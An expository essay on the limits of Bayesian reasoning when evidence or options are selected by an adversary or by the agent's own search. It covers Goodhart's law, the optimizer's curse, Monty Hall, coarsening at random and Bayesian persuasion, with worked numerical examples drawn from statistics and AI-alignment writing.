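# Why Bayesian reasoning protects poorly against adversarial optimization of a proxy

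## What Bayesian updating assumes about where data come from

Bayesian reasoning revises degrees of belief as evidence comes in, and it needs a description of how that evidence came about. This description is easy to give when a buyer tests goods drawn at random. It is much harder to give when the seller picks which goods to show, or when a computer searches a million designs for the one with the best predicted performance. The seller or the computer has then selected the inputs before the reasoner sees them, and the selection tends to favour inputs that the reasoner is wrong about. Researchers disagree about how well Bayesian reasoning protects against this. The dispute is mostly among those who study how to give goals to artificial agents, though the underlying statistics is older and more general.

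### One update, and two ways of drawing the sample

A shop owner considers buying a lot of a thousand used batteries. She knows two sorts of lot: good ones, in which 10% of the batteries are dead, and bad ones, in which half are. She thinks the two equally likely, so her *prior*, her belief before the data, is 50% for a good lot. She draws one battery at random and it works. The *likelihood* is the probability of that result under each hypothesis: 0.9 for a good lot, 0.5 for a bad one. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

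P(good | works) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.64

That 64% is her *posterior*, her belief after seeing the data. If she drew four more batteries at random and they all worked, it would rise to about 95%.

This reasoning depends on the 0.9 and the 0.5, which are correct because a random draw is a fixed process. The make-up of the lot determines how often a working battery turns up, and the owner's beliefs and hopes have no effect on it.

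If the seller chooses the five batteries and wants the sale, all five will work, because even a bad lot holds about 500 working batteries. The probability of seeing five working batteries is then 1 under both hypotheses, and the posterior should stay at 50%. An owner who keeps the old likelihoods will still arrive at 95%, even with correct arithmetic, because those likelihoods describe a process that did not take place. Ten hand-picked batteries will take her past 99%, whatever is in the lot.

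In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) state the general requirement that every hypothesis in a Bayesian test assign definite probabilities to the possible observations. They also remark that mapping works as long as the world "holds still", and describe a case where it fails because the observations depend on the prediction itself. Someone has to map the final route of a road still under construction, but the builders will read the map and then build the road to prove it wrong, so any map they are given will be false.

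### Proxies, selectors and the four Goodhart mechanisms

What an agent wants, its *true objective*, is often hard to measure, so the agent works with a score, the *proxy*, instead. Armstrong (2019), in *All I know is Goodhart*, uses the example of a nail factory where the true objective is nails and the proxy is straight pieces of metal. Counting pieces of metal may be a decent guide to how many nails an ordinary factory makes. But a very powerful manager who maximized the count would take over more and more of the world's metal production while the number of real nails fell.

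A *selector* is anything that determines which data or options reach the agent, such as a person or a search procedure. An *adversary* is a selector whose aims conflict with the agent's, as the battery seller's do. An *optimizer* is a procedure that searches options for the highest score, whether or not anyone intends harm.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimization causes the statistical relation between the proxy and the true objective to collapse, and it distinguishes four mechanisms. The basketball examples below come from Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017).

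| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high proxy also selects for the proxy's error | Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer is probably worse than the best player, who is shorter |
| Extremal | At extreme proxy values the usual relation no longer holds | Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 m, needed leg braces to walk |
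| Causal | Someone changes the proxy by a route that does not pass through the true objective | A person who wants to be taller notices that good players are tall, and takes up basketball |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the choice of proxy | Aspiring professionals lie about their height |

Bayesian reasoning seems best equipped to handle regressional error. Suppose the proxy is the true objective plus random noise, and the objective and the noise follow bell curves centred on zero with the same spread. An option that scores 3 then has an expected true value of 1.5, because on average half of its score is noise. An agent that knows both spreads can make this correction exactly.

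Extremal error is harder because ordinary data may contain almost no evidence of it. In Garrabrant's illustration, the proxy and the true objective follow correlated bell curves, but only points inside a large circle are possible. With a correlation of 0.8 and a circle of radius 5, only about one unrestricted draw in five thousand would fall outside the circle, so a modest sample looks the same as it would without the limit. From that sample, an analyst would predict that an option with a proxy of 4.9 has a true value of about 3.9, but no point in the circle with that proxy can have a true value above 1. A search that keeps sampling and keeps the option with the highest proxy improves on both scales for a while, but eventually it reaches the edge of the circle, where the boundary determines the true value and the correlation no longer matters.

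In the causal case, the agent learns a relation by observation and then acts on it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses a model of local wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, which then slow the wind. The model may have been perfectly accurate for a valley with no windmills.

On their account, adversarial cases work through the other three mechanisms, but another agent brings them about. One of their models shows how little warning past data may give. The regulator's proxy is its true objective plus some irrelevant quantity X, which is as often negative as positive. The opponent favours states in which X multiplied by the opponent's own goal is high. Over all possible states, that product has no correlation with the opponent's goal, so the opponent's choice appears not to advance that goal. But when the regulator selects for a high proxy, it also selects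 for high X. Among states with high X, the product and the opponent's goal rise together, so the two selections combined favour the opponent's goal.

### An opponent and a search

The term "adversarial" covers many different cases. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that the category is too broad to be very useful, and tentatively suggests a second problem, that it is defined in terms of agents while the regressional and extremal categories are defined in terms of statistics. For a Bayesian, the most important distinction is between an opponent who wants the agent to err and a search that merely ranks options by score.

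An opponent wants the agent to make a particular error. The battery seller needs the owner to overrate the lot, while a rival buyer would be happy to see her underrate it. An opponent can also study the agent and change tactics when the agent changes its method. The search isn't trying to cause errors. But an option's score is its true value plus the error in the score, so the top-ranked options disproportionately have large errors in their favour. *Detect Goodhart and shut down* likens this to overfitting in machine learning, where a model finds a strange solution that fits its training data and fails on anything else.

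Either way, serious errors are more common among the inputs that reach the agent than among those from which it learned its likelihood. If a scoring model is accurate on 99.9% of options, a search through a million options will include a thousand that it scores wrongly. If a few of those scores are large overestimates, one of those options may well rank first. The two kinds of selection also combine. Garrabrant notes that an adversary finds it easier to tamper with the few possibilities at the extreme of the proxy than with all of them, and the extreme is where a maximizing agent will look.

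### Does represented uncertainty remove the problem?

The optimistic view starts from the regressional case. Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, considered an executive who picks the project with the highest estimated value and is, on average, disappointed, even though no single estimate is biased. His remedy, taken from the decision analysts Smith and Winkler, was to state a prior for the true values and a distribution for the estimates given those values, apply Bayes' rule, and rank the projects by posterior mean. This lowers the high estimates, especially the noisier ones. Several commenters replied that the executive still wouldn't know where to get the prior.

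In *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, Armstrong (2019) made the much broader claim that an agent has no Goodhart problem left if it properly accounts for all the uncertainty about its goal. His example is a robot crossing a floor covered with objects. If it is penalized for running over a baby, it will run over the vases instead. But the robot could treat the penalty as one example of what people value and estimate what share of the other objects also matter. If its designers raise their estimate from one in twelve to one in nine and then to one in six, the robot can infer that they keep guessing too low and move straight to one in three.

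Armstrong's nail-factory essay shows that uncertainty about the true objective does little to protect an agent that has no information about the proxy's errors. The true objective is U = V + W, where V is the proxy and W is the unknown difference. If the agent considers every W exactly as likely as its opposite, −W, the two cancel, so the expected value of U is V and the agent maximizes the proxy as if it had no doubts. If the agent also knows that maximizing V does worse, by the true objective, than some default policy, it can rule out many candidates for W, and this can steer it away from the maximum. A commenter pointed out that it may not move far, because unless W has some known structure, the agent can look for a quite different policy that also scores very high on V and to which the new knowledge does not apply.

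In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski (2019) replied to Armstrong and withdrew his own earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning takes care of the regressional case. He began with the intuition that a weighted average of several roughly correct objectives is itself only roughly correct, so if maximizing one such objective is dangerous, it is unclear why maximizing the average should be safe. The average might withstand more optimization before failing, but that would be a difference of degree.

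His more precise objection concerns *calibration*, which means that no one could systematically improve the agent's estimates by shifting them up or down. A Bayesian agent rules out only disappointment that is predictable from its own prior. If the noise in the earlier example really has four times the variance the agent assumes, the option that scores 3 has an expected true value of 0.6, but the agent keeps forecasting 1.5. This bias can persist through a long run of disappointments, because updating corrects only errors that the agent's hypotheses allow for. Demski thinks that learning methods with a calibration guarantee would greatly reduce regressional error. They would do less about extremal error, since calibration comes from experience and the agent has rarely encountered extreme values.

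Bayesian guarantees usually rest on *realizability*, the assumption that one of the hypotheses in the model is true. The shop owner's model violates this assumption even though the lot really is either good or bad, because both of her hypotheses include a random draw and the seller is choosing the batteries. Demski and Garrabrant note that without realizability, the posterior may swing back and forth forever, probabilities may lose their calibration, and estimates of something as simple as an average may be arbitrarily bad. Even a fair coin can produce the swinging if an agent has only two hypotheses, that heads comes up a quarter of the time or that it comes up three quarters of the time. Each head triples the odds in favour of the second hypothesis and each tail divides them by three, so the agent keeps drifting between near-certainty in one false hypothesis and near-certainty in the other.

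Including the true hypothesis may not help enough when the hypotheses are about what to value. Suppose the true objective has a weight of 0.4 in the agent's mixture and a mistaken one has 0.6. Option A is worth 10 on both objectives, while option B is worth nothing on the true one and 20 on the mistaken one. The expected values are 10 and 12, so the agent picks B. Demski tentatively concludes that only a weight above one half guarantees the true objective any consideration, although he expects plausible candidates to overlap enough to make this less of a problem in practice.

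Armstrong conceded in the comments that his approach needs realizability. He hoped to secure it by defining human preferences as the output of a fixed procedure and making the space of candidates large enough to contain that output. He said the one-half argument holds only if the true objective is roughly linear in resources. If losing something essential counts as a disaster (−100, say, instead of option B's zero), the expected value of B drops to −28 and the agent does not choose it. Later that year, Armstrong's *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019) set out the conditions under which he thought there was little to fear. The ideal objective must be among the candidates and not start with an unfairly low probability. He considered this the hardest condition to ensure, because any preference for simple hypotheses will favour crude proxies over a complicated truth.

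The *AISC team report* (2023), written by participants in a research programme on AI safety, accepts that an agent with an ideal belief distribution can do no better than maximize expected value, and that this expected value does not overestimate the result on average. But a real agent has only an estimate of that distribution, so the expected value it calculates is itself a proxy for the one it ought to maximize, and Goodhart's law applies again one level up. The team hoped that the gap between proxy and target would at least be smaller at this level, and doubted that adding further levels would help.

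To Demski, the adversarial case seems to call for randomization, because an opponent who can predict a choice can prepare for it. In rock-paper-scissors, the safe strategy is to play each move a third of the time. He also mentions quantilizers, agents that pick at random from the better options in a trusted distribution. Yet he describes this sort of game-theoretic thinking as "more or less within the purview of Bayesianism". He objects that the simple recipe, in which the agent represents its uncertainty about the goal and then maximizes, leaves out whoever is choosing the inputs.

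In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), Armstrong defended Bayesian averaging against worst-case rules. By then he accepted that Goodhart problems remain whenever the agent's model omits a variable that matters. But he argued that any good reason for preferring a worst-case rule is information the agent can include in its Bayesian average. A commenter replied with the example of a driver who must cross a minefield that an enemy has laid to catch her, where every route passes over places that might be mined. If she can work out a probability for each possible placement of the mines, averaging is enough. But if she knows only what the enemy wants, she seems to need game theory. Her calculation then includes a search for the distribution of mines that is worst for her, because the enemy will have tried to choose it.

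## Evidence chosen by someone with an interest in the conclusion

The battery seller and the enemy laying mines both choose what someone else will encounter. This kind of influence is easiest to study when the sender cannot change the facts or lie about them, and chooses only which true facts to report. Someone who updates on the reported fact but ignores how the sender chose it is doing *naive conditioning*, and can reach badly wrong conclusions. A competent Bayesian models the sender too. If her model is right, her beliefs will be right on average, but the sender can still sometimes get the decision he wants.

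### Monty Hall and the host's choice

In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors. One hides a car and the other two hide goats, and she thinks each door is equally likely to hide the car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens a door she didn't pick, reveals a goat and offers to let her switch to the other closed door. Suppose she picked door 1 and he opened door 3. If she uses naive conditioning, she rules out door 3 and rescales the probabilities of doors 1 and 2 to 1/2 each, so she sees no reason to switch.

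The correct calculation needs the probability of the host's action in each case. If the car is behind door 2, he must open door 3. If it is behind door 3, he can't. If it is behind door 1, he is free to open either of the others, and q is the probability that he opens door 3. Then

P(car behind 1 | opens 3) = (1/3 × q) / (1/3 × q + 1/3 × 1) = q / (1 + q)

If the host flips a fair coin (q = 1/2), the answer is the textbook 1/3. If he avoids door 3 whenever he can (q = 0), the answer is 0, because he would have opened it only if the car were behind door 2. The naive answer of 1/2 is right only if he opens door 3 whenever he can (q = 1). Even then, it is wrong in the games where he opens door 2, because the car must be behind door 3.

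Naive conditioning must be wrong here because it would raise the probability of door 1 from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever door the host opened. If a contestant knows in advance that she will end up at 1/2, she should not start at 1/3.

She can still play well without knowing q. Since q/(1 + q) never exceeds 1/2, switching is never the worse choice, and over many games it wins two times out of three whatever the host's habits. *Safe Probability* (Grünwald, 2016) develops a theory of cases like this, in which a distribution may be false but still reliable for a particular use. Assuming that the host flips a fair coin may be wrong, but the mistake is harmless when deciding whether to switch. The naive distribution fails every definition of safety in the paper.

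This analysis assumes that the host must open a door and offer the switch. If he offers it only when the contestant has picked the car, switching always loses. More generally, suppose he always offers the switch when she has picked the car and offers it with probability r when she hasn't. After an offer, the probability that the car is behind her door is 1/(1 + 2r), so she should switch only if r is above 1/2. Unlike q, r affects whether she should switch, but she can't determine it from what she sees on the stage.

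### When the reported fact is enough

Naive conditioning does give the right answer in some cases, and the statisticians Heitjan and Rubin stated the condition for it in 1991. They called it *coarsening at random*, or CAR. A report U leaves some set of outcomes open, and CAR requires that the sender be equally likely to make that report under each of them:

P(report U | w) = P(report U | w′) for all possible outcomes w and w′ in U

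The likelihood is then a common factor that cancels from Bayes' rule, leaving the prior restricted to U and rescaled.

Grünwald and Halpern (2003), in *Updating Probabilities*, found that coarsening at random (CAR) rarely holds. It is certain to hold only if the possible reports never overlap, as when a questionnaire asks for a decade of birth. With two overlapping reports, it cannot hold for both unless the overlap has probability 0 or 1. In the Monty Hall problem, if the contestant picks door 1, the host in effect reports either "door 1 or 2" or "door 1 or 3". CAR requires each report to be equally likely wherever the car is among the doors it names. When the car is behind door 2, the host must say "1 or 2", so he must also always say "1 or 2" when it is behind door 1. By the same argument, he must always say "1 or 3" when the car is behind door 1, which is a contradiction.

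With three possible reports, CAR can hold only in special arrangements. In one, exactly two of the reports are true in every case, and the sender picks between them with equal probability. A host who ignored the contestant's pick and opened either goat door at random would fit, and if he opened door 3, the car really would be equally likely to be behind door 1 or door 2. Grünwald and Halpern also describe a more general process that satisfies CAR, in which someone picks a measuring instrument without regard to the state of the world, and the instrument and the world then determine the reading. A random draw from the battery lot works this way. The seller violates the condition because he looks at the batteries before he decides which to test.

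Donald Rubin had already applied the same idea to missing data in 1976. An analyst gets the same posterior whether or not she models the process that removed some of the values, provided two conditions hold. First, the data must be *missing at random*, meaning that, given the values that remain, the probability of this pattern of gaps does not depend on the missing values. Second, her prior must treat the parameters of the removal process as independent of the parameters she wants to learn. Rubin called the missing-data process *ignorable* when both conditions hold.

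A survey of incomes can mislead if high earners are less likely to answer. Suppose half the people in a town have high incomes, and 40% of them answer, compared with 80% of everyone else. Then 20% of the town reports a high income, 40% reports a low one and 40% doesn't answer. High earners make up a third of those who answer, and a larger survey would only estimate that wrong figure more precisely. The analyst couldn't detect the error from the answers, because a town where a third of the people have high incomes and everyone is 60% likely to answer would produce the same percentages.

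Gill, van der Laan and Robins proved in 1997 that for any frequencies of reports, some process satisfying coarsening at random (CAR) would generate them. Grünwald and Halpern add that when reports overlap, that process may have to give probability zero to outcomes the analyst considered possible. If she is sure those outcomes do occur, she can reject CAR, but she must rely on what she knows about the world and the sender, because no number of reports would give her a reason to reject it.

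### Eight heads out of twenty

A sender who wants the receiver to reach a particular conclusion can change how much his evidence should count without hiding much of it. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.5 or 0.8, and the receiver thinks the two equally likely. The sender, who wants her to believe 0.8, tosses the coin 20 times in private and shows her eight tosses, all heads. Each head is 1.6 times as likely if the probability is 0.8 as if it is 0.5, so a naive receiver multiplies her odds on 0.8 by 1.6 to the eighth power, or about 43.

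The correct likelihood ratio depends on what the sender would have shown if the 20 flips had come out differently. If he shows eight heads whenever he has at least eight, the receiver learns only that there were at least eight. A coin with bias 0.8 gives that result almost every time, and a fair coin gives it 87% of the time. The ratio is about 1.15, so the eight heads are very weak evidence that the coin is biased. If he shows every head he gets and no tails, the eight heads imply twelve tails, which strongly favors the fair coin.

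| How the eight heads reached the receiver | Likelihood ratio, 0.8 against 0.5 | Belief in 0.8, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The sender tossed eight times and showed everything | 43 | 98% |
| He tossed 20 times and shows eight heads if he has at least eight | 1.15 | 54% |
| He tossed 20 times and shows every head but no tails | about 1/1,400 | 0.07% |

A receiver who saw all 20 tosses would not need this correction, even if she looked at the heads first. This is part of what the statistician Philip Dawid called a selection paradox.

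A sensible receiver may also reach the last row of the table without being told the sender's policy. Suppose she treats a display of eight heads as coming from an average sender with eight or more. A sender with 20 heads would then do better to show all 20, because nobody with fewer can imitate him. Once he has left the group, the average of those who show eight falls, and the sender with 19 heads gains by showing 19. The same reasoning then applies to the sender with 18, and so on, until only a sender with exactly eight heads shows eight. Economists call this a *disclosure game*, in which the sender can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out the central result in 1981. If the receiver assumes the worst about whatever a sender leaves out, he gains nothing by leaving anything out, and she learns the truth even though he would have liked to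 hide it.

The reply that one should simply model the sender works best in this case. The receiver needs to know the sender's motive and that he has the evidence, but she doesn't need a record of his past behaviour. She must also be able to verify what he shows, and showing it must not burden him much.

Suppose the receiver doesn't know how many tosses there were, and thinks eight and 20 equally likely. If the sender always shows every head, a display of eight heads now has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.35, because it could mean eight heads from eight tosses or eight from 20. But the sender would no longer follow that policy. With ten heads from 20 tosses, he would rather show only eight, because showing ten would reveal that there were 20 tosses. So the receiver has to work out his policy and her own inference together, since each depends on the other.

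*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) studies several senders who can each disclose verifiable information. When disclosure is costly, each sender may reveal less if he expects the others to reveal more, and under some conditions additional senders leave the receiver worse off. Consulting additional interested parties therefore doesn't reliably protect her, even if she reasons correctly about all of them.

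### A judge who knows the prosecutor's policy

Now suppose the receiver knows exactly how the sender produces his evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to be right. Both think 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least one half. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, including which tests to order, which witnesses to call and what to ask them. The judge sees this design, and the prosecutor must report the result honestly.

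Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. She acquits everyone if the prosecutor doesn't investigate, and convicts only the 30 guilty people if he investigates perfectly. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a set of lecture notes, starts from the perfect investigation, which gives the guilty the label "convict", and makes it worse in steps. If the prosecutor redesigns the investigation so that ten innocent people also get the label, 75% of the 40 people with the label are guilty, so the judge still convicts them all. He can continue until the label covers 30 innocent people, when half of the people with the label are guilty and she is just willing to convict.

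In the optimal design, a guilty defendant always gets the incriminating result and an innocent one gets it with probability 3/7. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent. She reasons correctly, and she knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. The exact figure depends on her convicting when she is indifferent. If 29 innocent people in every 100 defendants got the incriminating result, instead of 30, she would strictly prefer to convict and would convict 59.

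Her beliefs are right on average. She ends at 50% for 60 defendants and at zero for 40, which averages to the 30% she began with. A correct Bayesian's posteriors must average to the prior, a constraint that naive conditioning violated in Monty Hall. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only constraint. For any spread of posteriors that averages to the prior, some investigation would produce it, so the prosecutor can choose whichever spread suits him.

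The constraint limits how far he can go. If the prior is p and the judge convicts at a probability of t or more, she can reach t at most p/t of the time, because otherwise her average probability would exceed p. With p = 0.3 and t = 0.5, this is 60%. A judge who demanded 90% certainty would convict at most a third of defendants. If only one defendant in a thousand were guilty, a sender could get a judge with a threshold of one half to convict at most one in 500. A naive judge lacks this protection against someone arguing for an improbable claim.

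Correct updating also ensures that the evidence doesn't leave the judge worse off by her own standards, because she could always ignore it. But it need not make her better off. Without an investigation, she acquits everyone and is right in 70 cases out of 100. With the prosecutor's investigation, she convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones, so she is again right in 70. Only the prosecutor benefits from the investigation. The judge now convicts 30 innocent people instead of acquitting 30 guilty ones, and she counts those errors as equally bad.

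The judge's beliefs are correct, but she doesn't control which decisions they lead to. The prosecutor can exploit this because her decision changes abruptly at a threshold probability of guilt. If she instead set a sentence of ten years multiplied by the probability of guilt, the average sentence would be three years under every investigation, and a prosecutor who cared only about total years served would gain nothing from his choice of investigation. But many decisions don't allow such gradual responses. An agent choosing whether to approve a plan, or which of two designs to build, is closer to the judge's position.

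Kamenica and Gentzkow's model also favors the judge by assuming that the sender cannot distort or conceal a result once he has it, and that the judge knows the exact probabilities behind each result. *Coordination Mechanisms with Partially Specified Probabilities* (Giordano, 2026) studies receivers who know only some true statistics of the process and fill in the rest by a fixed rule, such as spreading probability as evenly as the known facts allow. If there is a single receiver, and the prior and payoffs are rational numbers, the sender can then ensure that the receiver takes any action that would be best under some belief that rules out no possibility.

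Suppose the judge's prior probability of guilt is one third, so that if she knew how the investigation worked, she would convict at most two thirds of the time. The prosecutor tells her only that his investigation never clears a guilty defendant. Not knowing how it treats innocent people, she assumes that it clears half of them. An incriminating result then raises her probability of guilt to one half, and she convicts. In fact the investigation never clears anyone, so she convicts every defendant, although the prosecutor has told her nothing false. Her posterior is always one half, so even the guarantee that it equals her prior on average fails. Over many trials she might notice that no defendants are cleared, when her assumption implies that a third should be, but a single trial would give her no such warning.

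### Updating when nobody knows the policy

Receivers in practice often know less than this judge. Even with enough computing power to model a sender, they may be unable to list what he could have said. Grünwald and Halpern discuss a puzzle about a soldier, Judy Benjamin, who is lost in a region divided equally into Red and Blue territory. Her headquarters radios that if she is in Red territory, the odds are three to one that she is in a particular half of it. Then the radio dies. To condition on this message, she would have needed probabilities for everything headquarters might have said, and before the call she could hardly have guessed that this would include a conditional statement about odds.

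van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Probability Updating*, deal with an intermediate case. The receiver knows the prior probabilities of the outcomes and the full list of possible reports, and she knows that the reports are true, but she knows nothing about how the sender chooses among them. They treat this as a game. A quizmaster sees the outcome x and picks a true message y. The contestant sees y and states a probability Q(x | y) for each outcome, and then pays a penalty that depends on how well she predicted. A *minimax* contestant chooses her probabilities so that her expected penalty is as small as possible against the worst quizmaster.

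For *log loss*, where the penalty is −log Q(x | y), the solution has a simple form. In the hardest strategy for the quizmaster, an outcome has the same probability given every message that he uses and that leaves it open:

P(x | y) = P(x | y′) = q_x for all messages y and y′ in use that contain x

For any message the sender never uses, the q_x of the outcomes it leaves open must add up to no more than 1. Van Ommen and colleagues call this condition *reverse CAR*, or RCAR, because it makes the probability of an outcome constant across messages, whereas CAR makes the probability of a message constant across outcomes. CAR is an assumption about the sender that may be false, but RCAR identifies the worst-case sender, and a contestant who prepares for him has a guarantee against all the others.

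In Monty Hall this gives 1/3 for the contestant's own door and 2/3 for the other closed door, whichever one the host opens. Her expected log loss is then 0.64 (in natural logarithms), compared with 0.69 for naive conditioning, whatever the value of q. Naive conditioning does worse even against the host for whom its answer is sometimes right. But if the contestant knew that the host avoided door 3 whenever possible, she could do better than this cautious answer and reduce her expected loss to 0.46.

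Van Ommen and colleagues assume a host who wants to be as uninformative as possible. They acknowledge that such senders are rare, since a newspaper wants to sell copies and a company wants to look good, but they defend the assumption because the resulting guarantee holds whatever the sender wants. They also argue that the method is compatible with Bayesianism, since it amounts to recommending a particular prior over the sender's strategies. In Monty Hall, that prior is the fair coin that many Bayesians would have assumed anyway.

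The answer can depend on how the receiver measures error, which never happens with ordinary conditioning. For Monty Hall, the probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 are right for a wide range of penalties. But suppose door 3 is split into two half-doors, each with half of door 3's chance of hiding the car, and the host never opens one without the other. When he opens them, the minimax probability for the contestant's own door is 33% under log loss and about 38% under squared error.

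Minimax updating does protect the judge who knew only that the investigation never clears the guilty. An incriminating result is consistent with both guilt and innocence, while a clearance is consistent only with innocence. The worst-case sender always sends the less specific message when he can, so he would incriminate everyone. The minimax judge therefore learns nothing from an incriminating result, keeps her probability of guilt at one third and acquits, whereas the evenly spread guess had led her to convict everybody. But she would also acquit every guilty defendant if the investigation were thorough, because she can't tell a thorough investigation from one that incriminates everyone.

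The method helps a contestant even less if her host may decline to open a door. The worst host for her never opens one, so the prize could still be behind any of the three doors, and her guarantee is no better than if she had ignored him. If he does open door 3 and offer the switch, every probability from 1/3 to 2/3 for her own door is equally good by the minimax standard, so she can't use it to decide whether to switch.

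## Options chosen by the agent's own search

An agent that scores a list of options and picks the best sees every score, whereas the contestant and the judge see only what someone else lets them see. Nobody is trying to mislead the agent. Even so, the option it picks will on average turn out worse than its score, as with the executive choosing among projects. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

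### Why the top estimate is too high

Suppose three options are all worth 0, and the agent estimates each of them with random noise that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Any one estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. But the agent picks the option with the highest estimate, and the highest of three such estimates averages 3/(2√π), or about 0.85. The agent therefore expects, on average, 0.85 from an option worth 0. If it chose among ten such options it would expect 1.54, and among 10,000 it would expect 3.85.

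The same thing happens when the options differ in value. Write μ for an option's true value and V for an unbiased estimate of it, meaning one that is right on average. Let s be the option with the highest estimate and b the one that is really best. Then

E[V_s] ≥ E[V_b] = μ_b ≥ E[μ_s]

The first step holds because V_s is always the largest estimate, and the last holds because no option is worth more than the best one. So the estimate of the chosen option is, on average, at least as high as its value. The two averages are equal only if the noise never changes which option ranks first.

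The agent's average disappointment shrinks as the options move apart. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three equally spaced options, but their program contained an error, and they later published corrected figures (Smith and Winkler, 2007). With the options one unit apart, the agent picks the best one 73% of the time and is disappointed by 0.54 on average (originally reported as 0.22). With the options two units apart, it picks the best one 92% of the time and is disappointed by 0.21 on average (originally reported as 0.05).

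The original figures instead match the gap between the top estimate and the true value of the best option. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) calls this gap the global winner's curse, and calls the disappointment with the chosen option the selective winner's curse. The selective curse minus the global curse is always the regret, the value the agent loses by not choosing the best option. At a separation of one unit, the regret is 0.54 − 0.22 = 0.32.

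A forecast can therefore be far too high even when the choice behind it was good. The overestimates add up in a plan with many choices. Andrew Gelman discusses this case in a 2026 blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*. If a plan contains a hundred choices, each between two equally good options with unit noise, the agent will overrate the plan by about 56 units. The noise would mostly cancel in a sum of a hundred ordinary estimates.

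The agent also chooses worse when some estimates are noisier than others. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an encyclopedia-style article on AI safety, describes five actions worth 10 each, which the agent estimates with a noise of 2, and five worth −20 each, which it estimates with a noise of 100. The agent will pick one of the bad actions about nine times in ten, because the highest estimate among those five averages about 96.

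### The Bayesian correction

Smith and Winkler's remedy, which ranks options by posterior mean, comes down to a simple formula when true values and noise both follow bell curves. If true values are centred on 0 with variance 1, and the noise has variance σ², then an option with estimate x has a posterior mean of

x / (1 + σ²)

With unit noise, this halves every estimate. If the agent draws three options from this prior, its highest estimate averages 1.20, so its forecast averages 0.60, which is also the average value of the option it picks.

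The correction works for any number of options. The agent's estimates together determine which option has the highest posterior mean, and that posterior mean is the option's average value over all the situations in which the same estimates would have come up. The expected disappointment is therefore zero for every possible set of estimates, and so it is zero overall.

However, the guarantee holds only on average over the prior and may fail in any particular situation. When all three options are really worth 0, the Bayesian agent still forecasts 0.42 and gets 0. Its forecasts are right on average only because situations in which the best option is better than it predicts occur as often as the prior implies.

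The correction also improves the agent's choice among Arbital's ten actions. Suppose the agent's prior for each action's value is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 20. The agent then reduces an estimate of 96 whose noise has a standard deviation of 100 to about 4, and an estimate of 12.3 whose noise has a standard deviation of 2 to about 12.2. To do this, it must know which estimates are noisy.

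### Dawid's paradox

The posterior mean of the winning option depends on its estimate and on the noise, but not on whether it won. Dawid pointed this out in 1994. A Bayesian posterior already takes all the data into account, so it is the same whether the analyst named the option in advance or noticed it because it scored highest. Most non-Bayesian statisticians would insist on a correction if the option was noticed because of its score.

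Senn, in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*, illustrated the point with a simulated drug trial. In each run he drew the true effects of ten drugs from a bell curve with variance 1 and added noise with variance 4, so by the formula a drug's true effect should average 0.2 times its observed effect. In 500 runs he picked one of the ten drugs at random, and in another 500 he picked the one with the highest observed effect. The factor he estimated was 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the winners, a difference due to chance. The same factor was right for both groups, although the winners' true effects fell further below their observed effects in absolute terms because their observed effects were higher.

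Senn's explanation is that an analyst with this prior claims to know the whole population the drugs come from. She has in effect already compared the winner with an unlimited number of other drugs, so comparing it with the nine in the trial gives her no more information about it.

If she is unsure about the population, the other nine do matter. Chemists often test drugs in families, and a family may be good or bad as a whole. Senn modelled this with a *hierarchical prior*, which has one bell curve for the family's average effect and another for how much each drug differs from that average. He kept the total variance at 1, so the prior for any single drug was the same as before. In his example, the noise variance is 0.5, the winner has an observed effect of 3 and the other drugs average 1. The simple prior gives the winner a posterior mean of 2. If there are 100 drugs and all the variation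 lies between families, the posterior mean drops to about 1.0, because the winner's lead must then be luck. If three quarters of the variation lies within families, it rises to about 2.2.

Two analysts who agree completely about any one drug can therefore disagree by a factor of two about the best of a hundred. If they use all the scores, neither needs an extra correction for selection, but their estimates depend heavily on a part of the prior that did not matter when they considered drugs one at a time.

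### Scoring the same option again until it does well

Dawid's argument assumes that selection doesn't change the likelihood. Yekutieli's *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) gives an example in which it does. Students' abilities follow a bell curve with variance 1, a test measures ability with noise that also has variance 1, and colleges admit anyone who scores above 0. A college professor whose student scored 1 should estimate her ability at 0.5, the usual posterior mean, because each student took the test once and those who failed are absent from his class.

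A high-school teacher must also predict ability, but only from scores that would get a pupil into college. Yekutieli models this by fixing a pupil's ability and then drawing scores until one is above 0. For a score of 1, the right estimate is now only 0.10, since weak pupils get as many attempts as they need. The posterior is

P(ability | score) ∝ prior × likelihood / P(a score passes | ability)

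and the division favours abilities for which passing is rare.

An agent that scores 10,000 different designs once each and keeps the best is in the professor's position. If it instead runs a noisy test repeatedly on the same design and records only the first good result, it is in the teacher's position. It has then misled itself the same way the seller misled the shop owner.

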